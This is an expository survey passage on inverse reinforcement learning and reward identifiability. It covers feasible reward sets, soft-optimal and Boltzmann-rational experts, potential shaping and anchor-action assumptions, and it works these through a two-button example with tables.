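In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) keep many candidate reward functions and give each a probability. They start from a prior, the probabilities assigned before any observation, and update it using the expert's actions. This makes the assumptions explicit and shows how uncertain the observer still is. But if two reward functions predict the same behaviour and the prior makes one three times as likely as the other, it will remain three times as likely however much behaviour is observed.

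These rules matter less when the inferred reward is used only to find a policy. In feature matching, for example, the goal is a policy with the same average features as the expert's.

### Estimating the whole set

Another response is to estimate the set of all candidate rewards, called the feasible reward set, and postpone choosing one. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), Ng and Russell introduced this set implicitly, and a 2021 paper by Metelli and co-authors was the first to analyse how much data is needed to estimate it by exploring an environment.

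Metelli and colleagues found in 2023 how the data requirement grows. They consider tasks with S states, A actions and H steps, and let the learner ask what the expert would do in any state and where any action leads. An estimate counts as accurate if every reward function in the true set has a close match in the estimated set, and the other way round. A close match means that no single reward differs by more than ε. To achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ, any method needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of order

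(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

Sampling every state and action equally often is enough to match this, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as much data, as does doubling the number of states when that number is already large.

The set of reward functions that would make the expert optimal depends only on which actions the expert ever takes, not how often it takes them, because an optimal expert never takes a suboptimal action.

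Metelli and colleagues also found that common restrictions on the reward make the estimate unstable. Suppose one lever leads to room X 50.1% of the time and otherwise to room Y, while another leads to each room half the time. If only the rooms carry rewards, an expert who pulls the first lever must like X at least as much as Y. But an observer who estimates 49.9% instead of 50.1% would conclude the opposite. More data makes this mistake less likely, but not smaller. If rewards can also depend on the lever, a tiny bonus for pulling the first one is enough to offset the error. Requiring a minimum margin causes the same kind of instability, so two of Ng and Russell's simplifications are risky when the environment has to be estimated.

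*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, when the transition probabilities must be estimated, finding even one reward function that produces the expert's policy can take on the order of n log n samples for n states.

Many real tasks have far too many states for these methods. Lazzati and colleagues found that even when a small number of features describe both the rewards and the transitions, the number of samples needed from the expert still grows at least in proportion to the number of states. If the expert's policy is already known, the number of samples needed depends on the number of features instead. Infinitely many reward functions also make the expert optimal, so no algorithm can list them all.

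The CATY-IRL algorithm grades candidate reward functions instead of listing them. The grade is the difference between the highest expected return any policy could achieve under the candidate and the expert's expected return. A difference of zero means the candidate is feasible, and a small difference means the expert is nearly optimal under it. The algorithm uses the grade to accept or reject any candidate it is given. With suitable features, the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

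When the learner has only a fixed set of recordings and can't explore, some of the environment may stay unknown. *Reward Compatibility* reports that the learner can then estimate one set that lies inside the feasible set and another that contains it, but that it can't learn tighter bounds.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several imperfect experts. The observer states how far from optimal each expert might be, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy all these limits. Adding an expert can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Constant rewards also satisfy the limits, so the method needs a further rule to choose a useful candidate.

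### How the other policies compare

The expert's policy is optimal under every candidate reward function, though other policies may tie with it. The ranking of the other policies can differ from one candidate to another. Lazzati and colleagues write that "we do not and cannot know" how those policies perform under the expert's true reward.

The table below compares two candidate reward functions for the two-button expert. Both penalize the buttons the expert doesn't press and give zero reward otherwise. The first has a penalty of 3 for staying in A and 1 for leaving B. The second has a penalty of 1 for staying in A and 4 for leaving B. The agent is equally likely to start in either state.

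| Policy | Value under the first candidate | Value under the second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B and stay there (the expert) | 0 | 0 |
| Always switch | −1 | −4 |
| Never move | −3 | −1 |
| Go to A and stay there | −5 | −3.5 |

Always switching is second best under one candidate reward function and worst under the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues analysed the same two-state world with different labels and listed the rankings of policies, without ties, that some reward function can produce. Three of these rankings put this expert's policy first, with always switching second, third or last. All three also place never moving above going to A and staying there, so the observer can infer that ordering from the demonstration.

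The ranking of the other policies matters because learning algorithms often fail to find the best one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. For example, an agent trained on the first candidate might miss the expert's policy and learn to always switch, which earns only 1 less. If the expert's real reward is the second candidate, always switching is the worst of the four policies.

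## How much more does an expert reveal who does not always take the best action?

An optimal expert in the two-button world presses button 2 on every visit to A. An observer can conclude that button 2 is at least as good as button 1, but can't tell how much better it is. Now suppose a second expert presses button 2 on three quarters of its visits and button 1 on the rest. This expert makes mistakes, but how often it makes them may depend on how much better button 2 is. An observer who knows the rule connecting the two can calculate the difference in value from the frequency.

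### From frequencies to differences in value

The most common rule is the soft-optimal one, which follows from the entropy bonus in the courier example. Here λ stands for the weight of the bonus, which was α there. At the best mixture of actions, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(a) − λ log p(a) must be the same for every action. Its average over the actions is the expected Q plus the bonus, which is the value V of the state. So Q(a) − λ log p(a) = V, and solving for the probability gives the softmax policy:

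π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

If we divide the probabilities of two actions a and b, V cancels:

λ log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

The observer can estimate the left-hand side by counting button presses. With λ = 1, an expert who presses button 2 three times as often as button 1 has a gap in Q of log 3, or about 1.10. An expert who presses it 99 times out of 100 has a gap of about 4.60. For an optimal expert, the ratio is infinite however small the gap is, so the observer cannot work out the size of the gap.

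Researchers use two versions of this expert. The entropy-maximising expert described above accounts for its future randomness and values the entropy of its future choices. A Boltzmann-rational expert calculates Q as if it will act optimally from the next step on, but chooses noisily at every step. With the original rewards and λ = 1, the entropy-maximising expert presses button 2 in A about 59% of the time, slightly less than the Boltzmann-rational expert's 62%. The log-ratio formula holds for both experts, using each one's own Q.

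A soft-optimal expert also solves the problem of actions that never appear in the recording. It sometimes leaves B, so it keeps returning to A and eventually shows what every button does. After 100 visits to A with 25 presses of button 1, the estimated gap is 1.10 with a standard error of about 0.23. But an expert that rarely makes mistakes may take a long time to show every button, which also makes the size of the gap harder to measure. If the gap were 5 and λ were 0.5, the expert would press the wrong button only about once in 22,000 visits.

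### One free number per state

Q combines immediate and future reward, so knowing the gaps in Q doesn't yet give the reward function. Cao and colleagues prove exactly what is missing. Fix the environment, the discount factor, λ, and any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Then choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Their theorem says that exactly one reward function makes π the soft-optimal policy and v its value function:

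f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

There can't be more than one such f, because the softmax formula must hold with V = v and Q = f + γ Σ P v, and solving that formula for f gives this expression.

We still need to check that an expert with this reward has the values v. The soft Bellman equation is V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ). If we substitute v for the values of the next states, the future terms cancel and Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The right-hand side is then v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the equation, and because the equation has only one solution, v gives the expert's values.

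Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities per state, or n(k − 1) in total, so n numbers remain free. With 1,000 states and five actions, the observer has 4,000 independent probabilities for 5,000 rewards, which leaves 1,000 numbers free. One of these is harmless, because raising every v by the same amount only adds a constant to the reward.

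The formula closely resembles the one for an optimal expert, which had a free value for each state and an unknown penalty for each action the expert avoided. Here −λ log π(a | s) replaces the penalty. The observer knows this term, so only the state values are still free.

### Two rewards for the same expert

Suppose the expert presses the better button with probability 3/4 in both states, and that λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. The table gives the rewards for two choices of v, each written as the value of A followed by the value of B.

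| State | Button | Probability | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (stay) | 1/4 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| A | 2 (move) | 3/4 | −0.29 | −1.29 |
| B | 1 (stay) | 3/4 | −0.29 | 0.71 |
| B | 2 (move) | 1/4 | −1.39 | 0.61 |

For example, the reward for staying in B when v = (0, 2) is log(3/4) − 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 0.71.

With v = (0, 0), the future is worth nothing in either state, so the Q-values equal the rewards, and exp(−1.39) = 0.25 and exp(−0.29) = 0.75 match the expert's action probabilities. With v = (0, 2), ending up in B adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to an action's value. In A, the Q-values are −1.39 for staying and −1.29 + 1 = −0.29 for moving, the same as before. In B, they are 0.71 + 1 = 1.71 for staying and 0.61 for moving. The gap is still 1.10, so the expert still stays three times out of four.

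The two reward functions describe very different motives. With v = (0, 0), the expert likes pressing certain buttons and doesn't care where they lead. With v = (0, 2), it hardly cares which button it presses, but receives 2 more per press in B than in A. Nobody could distinguish these motives from recordings made in this environment, but the motives could lead to different behaviour if someone rewired the buttons.

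The reward for v = (0, 0) is the logarithm of the policy. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward always fits the behaviour perfectly, whatever the expert's true reward is. It restates the behaviour as a reward function. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted expert of this kind, because they make the probability of a recording depend on the sum of its rewards without accounting for how the expert values future states.

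Even so, the soft-optimal expert reveals how the other policies rank, which the optimal expert did not. Suppose again that the agent is equally likely to start in either state, and ignore the entropy bonus.

| Policy | Value if v = (0, 0) | Value if v = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B and stay there | −0.58 | 0.42 |
| Always switch | −1.67 | −0.67 |
| Never move | −1.67 | −0.67 |
| Go to A and stay there | −2.77 | −1.77 |

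Every policy is worth 1 more under v = (0, 2), so the ranking is the same. The terms containing v are potential shaping with −v as the potential, so they add only the value of v at the starting state, which here averages 1. An agent that fails to find the best policy can therefore use any of the candidates to choose the next best policy, as long as the environment stays the same. Data from a second, sufficiently different environment could also show which candidate is right.

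### Hidden reasons instead of random choices

Economists reached the same result earlier by modelling people who never choose at random. Harold Zurcher, the maintenance head in Rust's study of bus engines, knew things about each bus that weren't in the economist's data. He might replace one engine and keep another with the same mileage because the first was making a strange noise. Dynamic discrete choice models represent this kind of private knowledge by adding a hidden amount ε(a) to the reward for each action, with new amounts drawn at every step. The person sees these amounts and takes the best action, but the choices look random to an observer who sees only the state.

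If the hidden amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability that action a is best is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where σ is the scale of the distribution. This is the softmax policy with σ in place of λ. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if the hidden amounts average zero and σ and λ are both 1, the two models have the same Q-values, policy and distribution of recordings. Therefore, no amount of data on states and actions could show which model is true.

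The entropy bonus corresponds to the hidden rewards that the expert collects. The expert takes a generally unattractive action only when its hidden reward is unusually high. The hidden reward that comes with a chosen action averages −σ log π(a | s). In the example, this is 1.39 for the rarer button and 0.29 for the more common one. Weighted by how often the expert presses each button, the average is 0.56, which is the entropy of a choice with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4.

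The interpretations still differ in what they imply about the expert's interests. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the bonus as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. A device that corrected every press of button 1 in A would help the expert if those presses were mistakes, but would do harm if the expert had a hidden reason for each of them. Rawat and Rust favour hidden reasons, because they see no clear economic reason for people to care about the entropy of their own policy. They also mention Matějka and McKay, who derived the softmax formula for a single choice by someone for whom learning about the options takes effort.

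Economists started towards the identification result by trying to speed up methods like Rust's, which solve the Bellman equation repeatedly. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoided much of this work by showing that the value of the future can often be calculated from the probabilities of people's choices, which can be estimated from the data. The underlying theorem converts choice probabilities into differences in value and back. When the hidden amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, the conversion is the log-ratio formula.

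Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, then worked out how much of the reward function remains undetermined. In Kang's restatement, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities in the same environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping. This is the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe with the free function v. The agreement is reassuring about the mathematics, but both results assume the same relationship between values and choices, so it isn't independent evidence that people's choices follow that relationship.

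### Rewards that depend on the next state

The reward is ambiguous in a further way if it can also depend on where an action leads. Suppose button 2 in A becomes unreliable, so that it reaches B half the time and otherwise leaves the expert in A. The expert might receive 1 for every press, 2 for reaching B and 0 for staying in A, or −8 for reaching B and 10 for staying in A. The average is 1 in each case. The expert has to choose a button before it knows the outcome, so only the average affects its choice.

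Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It is any change to R(s, a, s′) that preserves the average reward for each state and action, so the rewards for impossible transitions can change arbitrarily. In the original environment, button 1 in A never leads to B, so the reward for going from A to B with button 1 could be a million without affecting anything.

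They prove that the policy of a soft-optimal expert, in either of the two versions, determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. They also prove that knowing every Q-value exactly would remove the ambiguity due to shaping but not that due to redistribution. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, redistribution cannot change it, so only shaping remains, as in the theorem of Cao and colleagues.

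All these results assume finitely many states and actions, but a driver can turn the wheel to any angle within a range. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards. The expert's behaviour is then described by a probability density over actions instead of a probability for each action. They find that this behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that affect only events of probability zero. For example, changing the reward for one exact steering angle makes no difference, because the driver has zero probability of choosing exactly that angle.

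They also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and distance from the kerb. A change in the weights then leaves the behaviour the same only if the resulting change in reward is one of these two kinds. For the weights that can be identified from behaviour, they show that the squared error of a standard IRL method shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recordings. Continuous spaces therefore don't introduce a new kind of ambiguity, and with suitable features the remaining ambiguity can be small.

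### Knowing the noise

The observer can infer the size of the gaps only by assuming how randomness in the expert's choices depends on value, including the scale λ. The action frequencies depend only on the ratio of Q to λ, so if λ is 10 instead of 1, the same frequencies imply that every gap and every candidate reward function is ten times larger. This matters little if λ is the same everywhere, because multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change how policies rank.

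λ matters more if the expert is more careless in some states than in others. Suppose λ is 1 in A but 2 in B. The expert's frequencies of 3/4 now imply a gap of 1.10 in A and 2.20 in B. Leaving B is therefore a worse mistake than staying in A, so never moving is better than always switching. The two policies were tied when λ was the same in both states.

The form of the noise matters too. If the hidden amounts followed a normal distribution with the same spread as the Gumbel one, a frequency of 3/4 would imply a gap of 1.22 instead of 1.10, and a frequency of 99% would imply 4.22 instead of 4.60. Errors of this size may be tolerable. But suppose the expert always aims for the best button and its finger slips on a quarter of all presses, however large the gap is. The recording would look the same, but the frequency of 3/4 would depend only on how often the finger slips. The gap could be 0.001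 or 1,000, and the observer would learn no more about it than from an optimal expert.

The quality of the fit does not reveal this problem, because the theorem shows that every policy with positive probabilities, including the clumsy expert's, has rewards that fit it perfectly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues similarly write that when people compare two recorded behaviours, their errors reveal the size of a difference only under certain kinds of noise. They also write that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

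## What further observations or assumptions make the reward identifiable?

A soft-optimal expert's policy leaves the value of each state undetermined. An observer can find these values by observing behaviour under the same reward function in different conditions. Otherwise, the observer has to assume something about the reward.

### A second discount factor or a second environment

Suppose two soft-optimal experts share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in different environments. The observer knows both policies, both discount factors, both environments and λ. Although many reward functions fit each policy alone, few fit both.

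Take two reward functions that fit both experts, and let D(s, a) be the difference between them. Switching from one to the other changes the first expert's values by some amount w(s) and the second expert's by some amount u(s). The policies stay the same, so the policy terms in the formula of Cao and colleagues cancel and leave

D(s, a) = w(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = u(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

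for every state and action. Cao and colleagues call the pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if these equations force w or u to be constant. D is then constant too. Their theorem says that for such a pair, either no reward function fits both experts, or exactly one does, up to a constant.

The two-button example has four of these equations. The table gives them for two pairs of experts. The experts in the first pair differ only in their discount factors. Those in the second pair have the same discount factor γ, but the buttons in B are swapped for the second expert, so that button 1 leads to A and button 2 stays in B.

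| State | Button | Different discount factors | Buttons swapped in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1 − γ₁)w(A) = (1 − γ₂)u(A) | (1 − γ)w(A) = (1 − γ)u(A) |
| A | 2 | w(A) − γ₁w(B) = u(A) − γ₂u(B) | w(A) − γw(B) = u(A) − γu(B) |
| B | 1 | (1 − γ₁)w(B) = (1 − γ₂)u(B) | w(B) − γw(B) = u(B) − γu(A) |
| B | 2 | w(B) − γ₁w(A) = u(B) − γ₂u(A) | w(B) − γw(A) = u(B) − γu(B) |

When the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ differ, let dw = w(B) − w(A) and du = u(B) − u(A). Subtracting the first row from the third gives (1 − γ₁)dw = (1 − γ₂)du, and subtracting the second row from the first gives γ₁dw = γ₂du. Adding these equations gives dw = du, so γ₁dw = γ₂dw. Since γ₁ ≠ γ₂, dw must be 0, so w(A) = w(B).

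For the swapped buttons, the first row gives w(A) = u(A), and the second row then gives w(B) = u(B). Putting both into the third row gives w(B) = w(A), provided γ isn't zero.

Either change would therefore show whether the expert presses the better button 75% of the time because it likes those buttons or because it likes being in B, where each press earns 2 more than in A. An expert with the same reward but a discount factor of 0 instead of 0.5 ignores the future. It would still press the better button 75% of the time if it likes the buttons, but only about 52% of the time if it likes being in B. If the buttons in B were swapped so that button 1 led to A, an expert who likes the buttons would still press button 1 there 75% of the time, while one who likes being in B would press it about 29% of the time.

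Cao and colleagues tried this on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave a fitting algorithm the exact policy of an expert with a discount factor of 0.95 and ran it from six random starting points. Each run reproduced the policy almost perfectly but returned a wrong reward function. When they added the exact policy of an expert with a discount factor of 0.25, the runs consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. They also proved that two discount factors are always enough in a version of Kalman's problem with one state variable, a quadratic reward and normally distributed noise.

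All this assumes that the observer knows the discount factors, though Rawat and Rust cite work showing that experts with different planning horizons can reveal both them and the rewards. It also assumes that the experts share the same reward, which the observer can only partly check. In the two-button world, the observer can add up how much an expert prefers button 2 to button 1 in each of the two states. The effects of the future cancel in this sum, so two experts with the same reward must have the same sum.

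Experts with different rewards can also pass this check. Suppose two experts have the same reward except in B, where the first receives 2 more per press and the second receives 3 more. Their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. An observer who assumes a common reward will conclude that B gives 1 more per press. That reward fits both policies exactly, though neither expert has it.

One way to reduce this risk is to watch a single expert whose environment changes. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest this for economics, where conditions change all the time. This assumes that the expert's tastes stay the same.

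### Checking the condition in larger environments

Solving the equations by hand is impractical with more than a few states, so Rolland and colleagues replaced the value-distinguishing condition with an equivalent one that a computer can check. Their test places the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side for each action a, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities for that action, and stacks the results for all actions. With n states, the resulting matrix has 2n columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, which means that its columns satisfy only one linear relation, the one corresponding to the harmless constant. In the two-button example, the matrix has four columns, and either of the changes above gives it rank 3.

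If only the discount factors differ, a simpler test uses the differences between the first action's transition matrix and that of each other action. The reward is identifiable if stacking these differences gives a matrix of rank n − 1, which requires the actions to lead to sufficiently different states.

Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the condition held in all of them. It also held in a grid of 100 squares where moves sometimes have unintended results, both for two experts facing different amounts of this noise and for two experts with different discount factors facing the same noise.

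Random problems are an easy test, though, because real environments often contain things that nobody can influence, such as the weather or the stock market. If the reward were 10 higher on every windy day, no expert would act differently, because no action changes the wind. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such environments the reward is never fully identifiable, however many experts the observer watches. Not knowing the missing part often does no harm, because it doesn't affect which actions are best.

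### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can design the environments needs few of them to identify the reward. Amin and Singh consider an optimal expert whose reward depends only on the state. The expert's choice between two options shows which is better but not by how much, so the experimenter has to design choices that depend on the size of the difference.

The experimenter first finds the best and worst states. To find the best, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the expert stay in its current state or switch to the other state in the pair, as in the two-button world. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way.

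Next, every remaining state offers a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the expert is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The experimenter finds each state's indifference point by repeatedly halving the range of possible α, for all states at once. For d states and a permitted error of ε, the whole procedure takes on the order of log(d/ε) environments. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, it takes fewer than 30.

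Amin and Singh call such control over the environment unrealistic. When the experimenter can only choose from a given list of environments, they suggest always picking the one that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in volume with n environments, this greedy method comes within ε of that reduction using at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

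They tested an approximate version in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the experimenter could only move the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method's largest error on any square averaged more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 for the greedy method and 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy method had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. The simulated expert always acted optimally, so these results don't show how well the method would work with a real mouse.

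### Assuming that part of the reward is known

Often there is only one expert in one environment, and the missing numbers have to come from an assumption. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state, which they call the anchor action. It is often the choice to do nothing or to go elsewhere, with a reward of 0. Rearranging the softmax formula for the anchor action gives

v(s) = R(s, anchor) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, anchor) v(s′) − λ log π(anchor | s).

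Everything here is known except v. With n states there are n linear equations for n values, and the equations have exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The values then determine all the other rewards.

Suppose the observer of the two-button expert assumes that button 1 gives a reward of 0 in both states. The equations then give v(A) = 2.77 and v(B) = 0.58, which imply a reward of 2.20 for moving from A to B and −2.20 for leaving B. An expert with these rewards would behave exactly as the recorded expert does. So would an expert with the rewards computed by assuming that button 1 gives 5 in A and −3 in B. Rawat and Rust therefore warn that if the assumed rewards, or anchor, are wrong, the resulting rewards will still fit the behaviour perfectly but will be wrong, and predictions for a changed environment may be wrong too.

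*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that knowing the average reward in each state under some reference policy is enough, even without knowing any one action's reward. Knowing an anchor action's reward is the special case in which the reference policy always takes that action. Another common choice is to assume that the rewards in each state add up to zero. For the two-button expert, this gives 0.55 for the better button and −0.55 for the worse one in both states. This assumption rules out an expert who likes being in B whichever button it presses.

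The average can also come from data. Van der Laan and colleagues mention a separate dataset that records the rewards of actions drawn from the reference policy. Where such data exist, measuring the average seems much safer than setting it by convention.

### Assuming that only the state matters

If the reward depends only on the state, any preference between the buttons in A must come from the value of the states they lead to. The two-button expert's preference for moving, 1.10, must therefore equal 0.5 × [v(B) − v(A)]. This makes B's value 2.20 higher than A's, and the reward in B is also 2.20 higher.

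The table compares the results of these assumptions when the expert's true reward is the one that gives 2 more per press in B, shifted by a constant so that it starts at 0. The rewards in all four columns produce the same behaviour in the original environment. The last row gives the predictions if someone swaps the buttons in B.

| | True reward | Assuming button 1 pays 0 | Assuming each state averages 0 | Assuming only the state matters |
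|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, button 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 | 0 |
| A, button 2 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.55 | 0 |
| B, button 1 | 2.10 | 0 | 0.55 | 2.20 |
| B, button 2 | 2.00 | −2.20 | −0.55 | 2.20 |
| Button 1 presses in B after the swap | 29% | 95% | 75% | 25% |

The state-only assumption does best here because it is nearly true. The expert cares a lot about being in B and very little about the buttons. If the expert cared only about which buttons it pressed, the state-only assumption would do badly and the zero-average assumption would be exactly right.

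Unlike an anchor, the state-only assumption can be inconsistent with the data. It implies that the expert prefers B to A equally strongly wherever it chooses between them. If the expert moved from A to B 75% of the time but stayed in B only half the time, no state-only reward would fit. Cao and colleagues' general test checks whether a set of linear equations for the values has a solution. Passing doesn't prove the assumption, since the true reward in the table passes even though it depends slightly on the button.

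Even when the reward depends only on the state, it may not be unique. Suppose a courier alternates between the depot and the street, whatever action they take. With a discount factor of 0.5, adding 1 to the reward at the depot and subtracting 2 from the reward on the street changes none of the courier's choices. To exclude such cases, Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some state has actions that can lead to each of them, or if a chain of such links joins them. If outcomes are deterministic, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The same holds for uncertain outcomes if each state offers enough independent actions.

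The assumption is most misleading when the expert cares how it gets somewhere. For example, a driver who finds left turns stressful will seem to dislike the streets that left turns lead to.

### Assuming a fixed reward and watching a deadline approach

An expert with a deadline plans less far ahead as the deadline approaches, so one expert can provide much the same information as several with different discount factors. Suppose the two-button expert knows which press will be its last. If it likes the buttons for their own sake, it will press the better one 75% of the time to the end. If it likes being in B, it will press that button 75% of the time until the last press and then only 52% of the time, because there will be no later press in B to enjoy.

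This works only if the reward stays the same over time and the observer knows what the expert receives at the end. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) analysed environments with no randomness and no reward after the deadline. Cao and colleagues extended the result to uncertain outcomes and any known final reward. Their result requires that, after some fixed number of steps, the expert could be in any state, which again excludes the alternating courier. The expert's possible plans must also differ enough in the time spent in each state.

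The deadline can be short. In a deterministic environment, if the expert can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough. The two-button world needs only two steps. But the observer has to see many short recordings, because each one shows only one last press.

If the expert's preferences change over time, this method can infer a badly wrong reward. A worker who tires and slows down at the end of a shift looks like someone who never enjoyed the work and did it only for what came later.

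### Assuming few features or few changes

The observer can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Then only the weights are unknown, and there may be far fewer of them than states. Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. Two experts facing different amounts of fluctuation aren't enough to identify an arbitrary reward, since the matrix has rank 552 instead of the required 799.

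They then assumed that the firm's reward is a weighted combination of its output, remaining capital and investment. Under this assumption, the behaviour of the same two experts identified all three weights exactly. The constant was also determined, because adding a constant to the reward would produce one that these features can't express.

If an important feature is missing, the observer may find no exact fit, which is at least a sign of a problem. An observer who settles for the best approximate fit will tend to attribute the missing feature's influence to features that resemble it. For example, if jobs are left out, a manager who wants to protect them may appear to value machinery.

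The reward can change over time, as when an animal explores, becomes thirsty and later heads home. If it could change arbitrarily at every step, each step would add new unknowns. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, then starting another. They prove that no other explanation has fewer changes, but more than one reward may still explain the behaviour within a period.

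Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards built from a small number of unknown features. They arrange the rewards in a table with one column per time step and look for a table of low rank, which means that all its columns are mixtures of a few basic ones. On a simulated grid with a home and a water source, the method recovered features that closely matched the true ones. But many sets of features describe the same rewards equally well, so they had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which is only possible when the true features are already known.

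Both methods are biased towards simple explanations. If an animal's thirst grows gradually, a search for the fewest changes may represent this as a single sudden increase.

### Identifiable rewards can still be hard to estimate

A reward that is identifiable with unlimited data can still be impossible to recover from any realistic amount. Suppose the second two-button expert has a discount factor of 0.49 instead of 0. The theorem still applies because 0.49 differs from 0.5. But an expert who likes being in B would now press the better button 74.6% of the time, compared with 75% for one who likes the buttons. Telling these apart by two standard errors takes about 50,000 visits to A, whereas it takes about 20 when the second discount factor is 0. In this example, any error in the measured preference is divided by the difference between the discount factors, which is now 0.01, so the error grows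 a hundredfold.

Mathematicians call such a problem badly conditioned. Cao and colleagues suggest checking for it with the singular values of the linear equations, which measure how much different changes in the unknown values affect the observed behaviour. The smallest singular value is always zero because of the harmless constant. If the second smallest is close to zero, some other change in the values barely affects the behaviour, and small errors in the policy can cause large errors in the reward.

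Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can make a matrix appear to have a higher rank than it has. According to Rolland and colleagues, the reward is certain to be identifiable if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each transition table. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε. Here too, halving the error takes about four times as much data.

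Identifying a changing reward from recorded behaviour can take a lot of data, even in a small world. Shehab and colleagues simulated an expert whose reward changed five times in 50 steps on a grid of 25 squares. Their algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy, but it needed 8 million recordings to do the same without it. With 1 million recordings it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. When there is less data, a wider range of policies is consistent with it, and the algorithm picks the simplest explanation that any of those policies permits.

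An observer who can choose the second environment should therefore look for one where the remaining candidates predict clearly different behaviour. Swapping the buttons in B would usually let the observer distinguish the true reward, which predicts 29%, from the one in which button 1 gives 0, which predicts 95%, after a handful of presses. Distinguishing the true reward from the state-only one, which predicts 25%, would take about 400 visits to B.

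## When does the remaining ambiguity lead to wrong behaviour?

An observer without a second environment or a safe assumption still faces many candidate rewards. Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call the ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result.

They treat both the data and the use as functions of the reward. Let f(R) be the data that an expert with reward R would produce, and let g(R) be what the designer wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient if

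f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

If the aim is to know the reward itself, then g(R) = R and no ambiguity is acceptable. The test also shows that later steps can't restore lost information. For example, an algorithm that reduces its data to Q-values can't then do anything that requires more information than the Q-values contain.

The table applies the test to four kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each and a correct behavioural model. In the last two rows, people say which of two recordings they prefer. Noisy judges make more mistakes when the two recordings are close in value, much as a soft-optimal expert does with actions.

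| Data | Best policy, same environment | Ranking of all policies, same environment | Best policy, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert who uses every best action | Yes | No | No |
| Soft-optimal expert | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy comparisons | Yes | Yes | Only if no new transitions become possible |
| Noise-free comparisons | Only if nothing is random | No | No |

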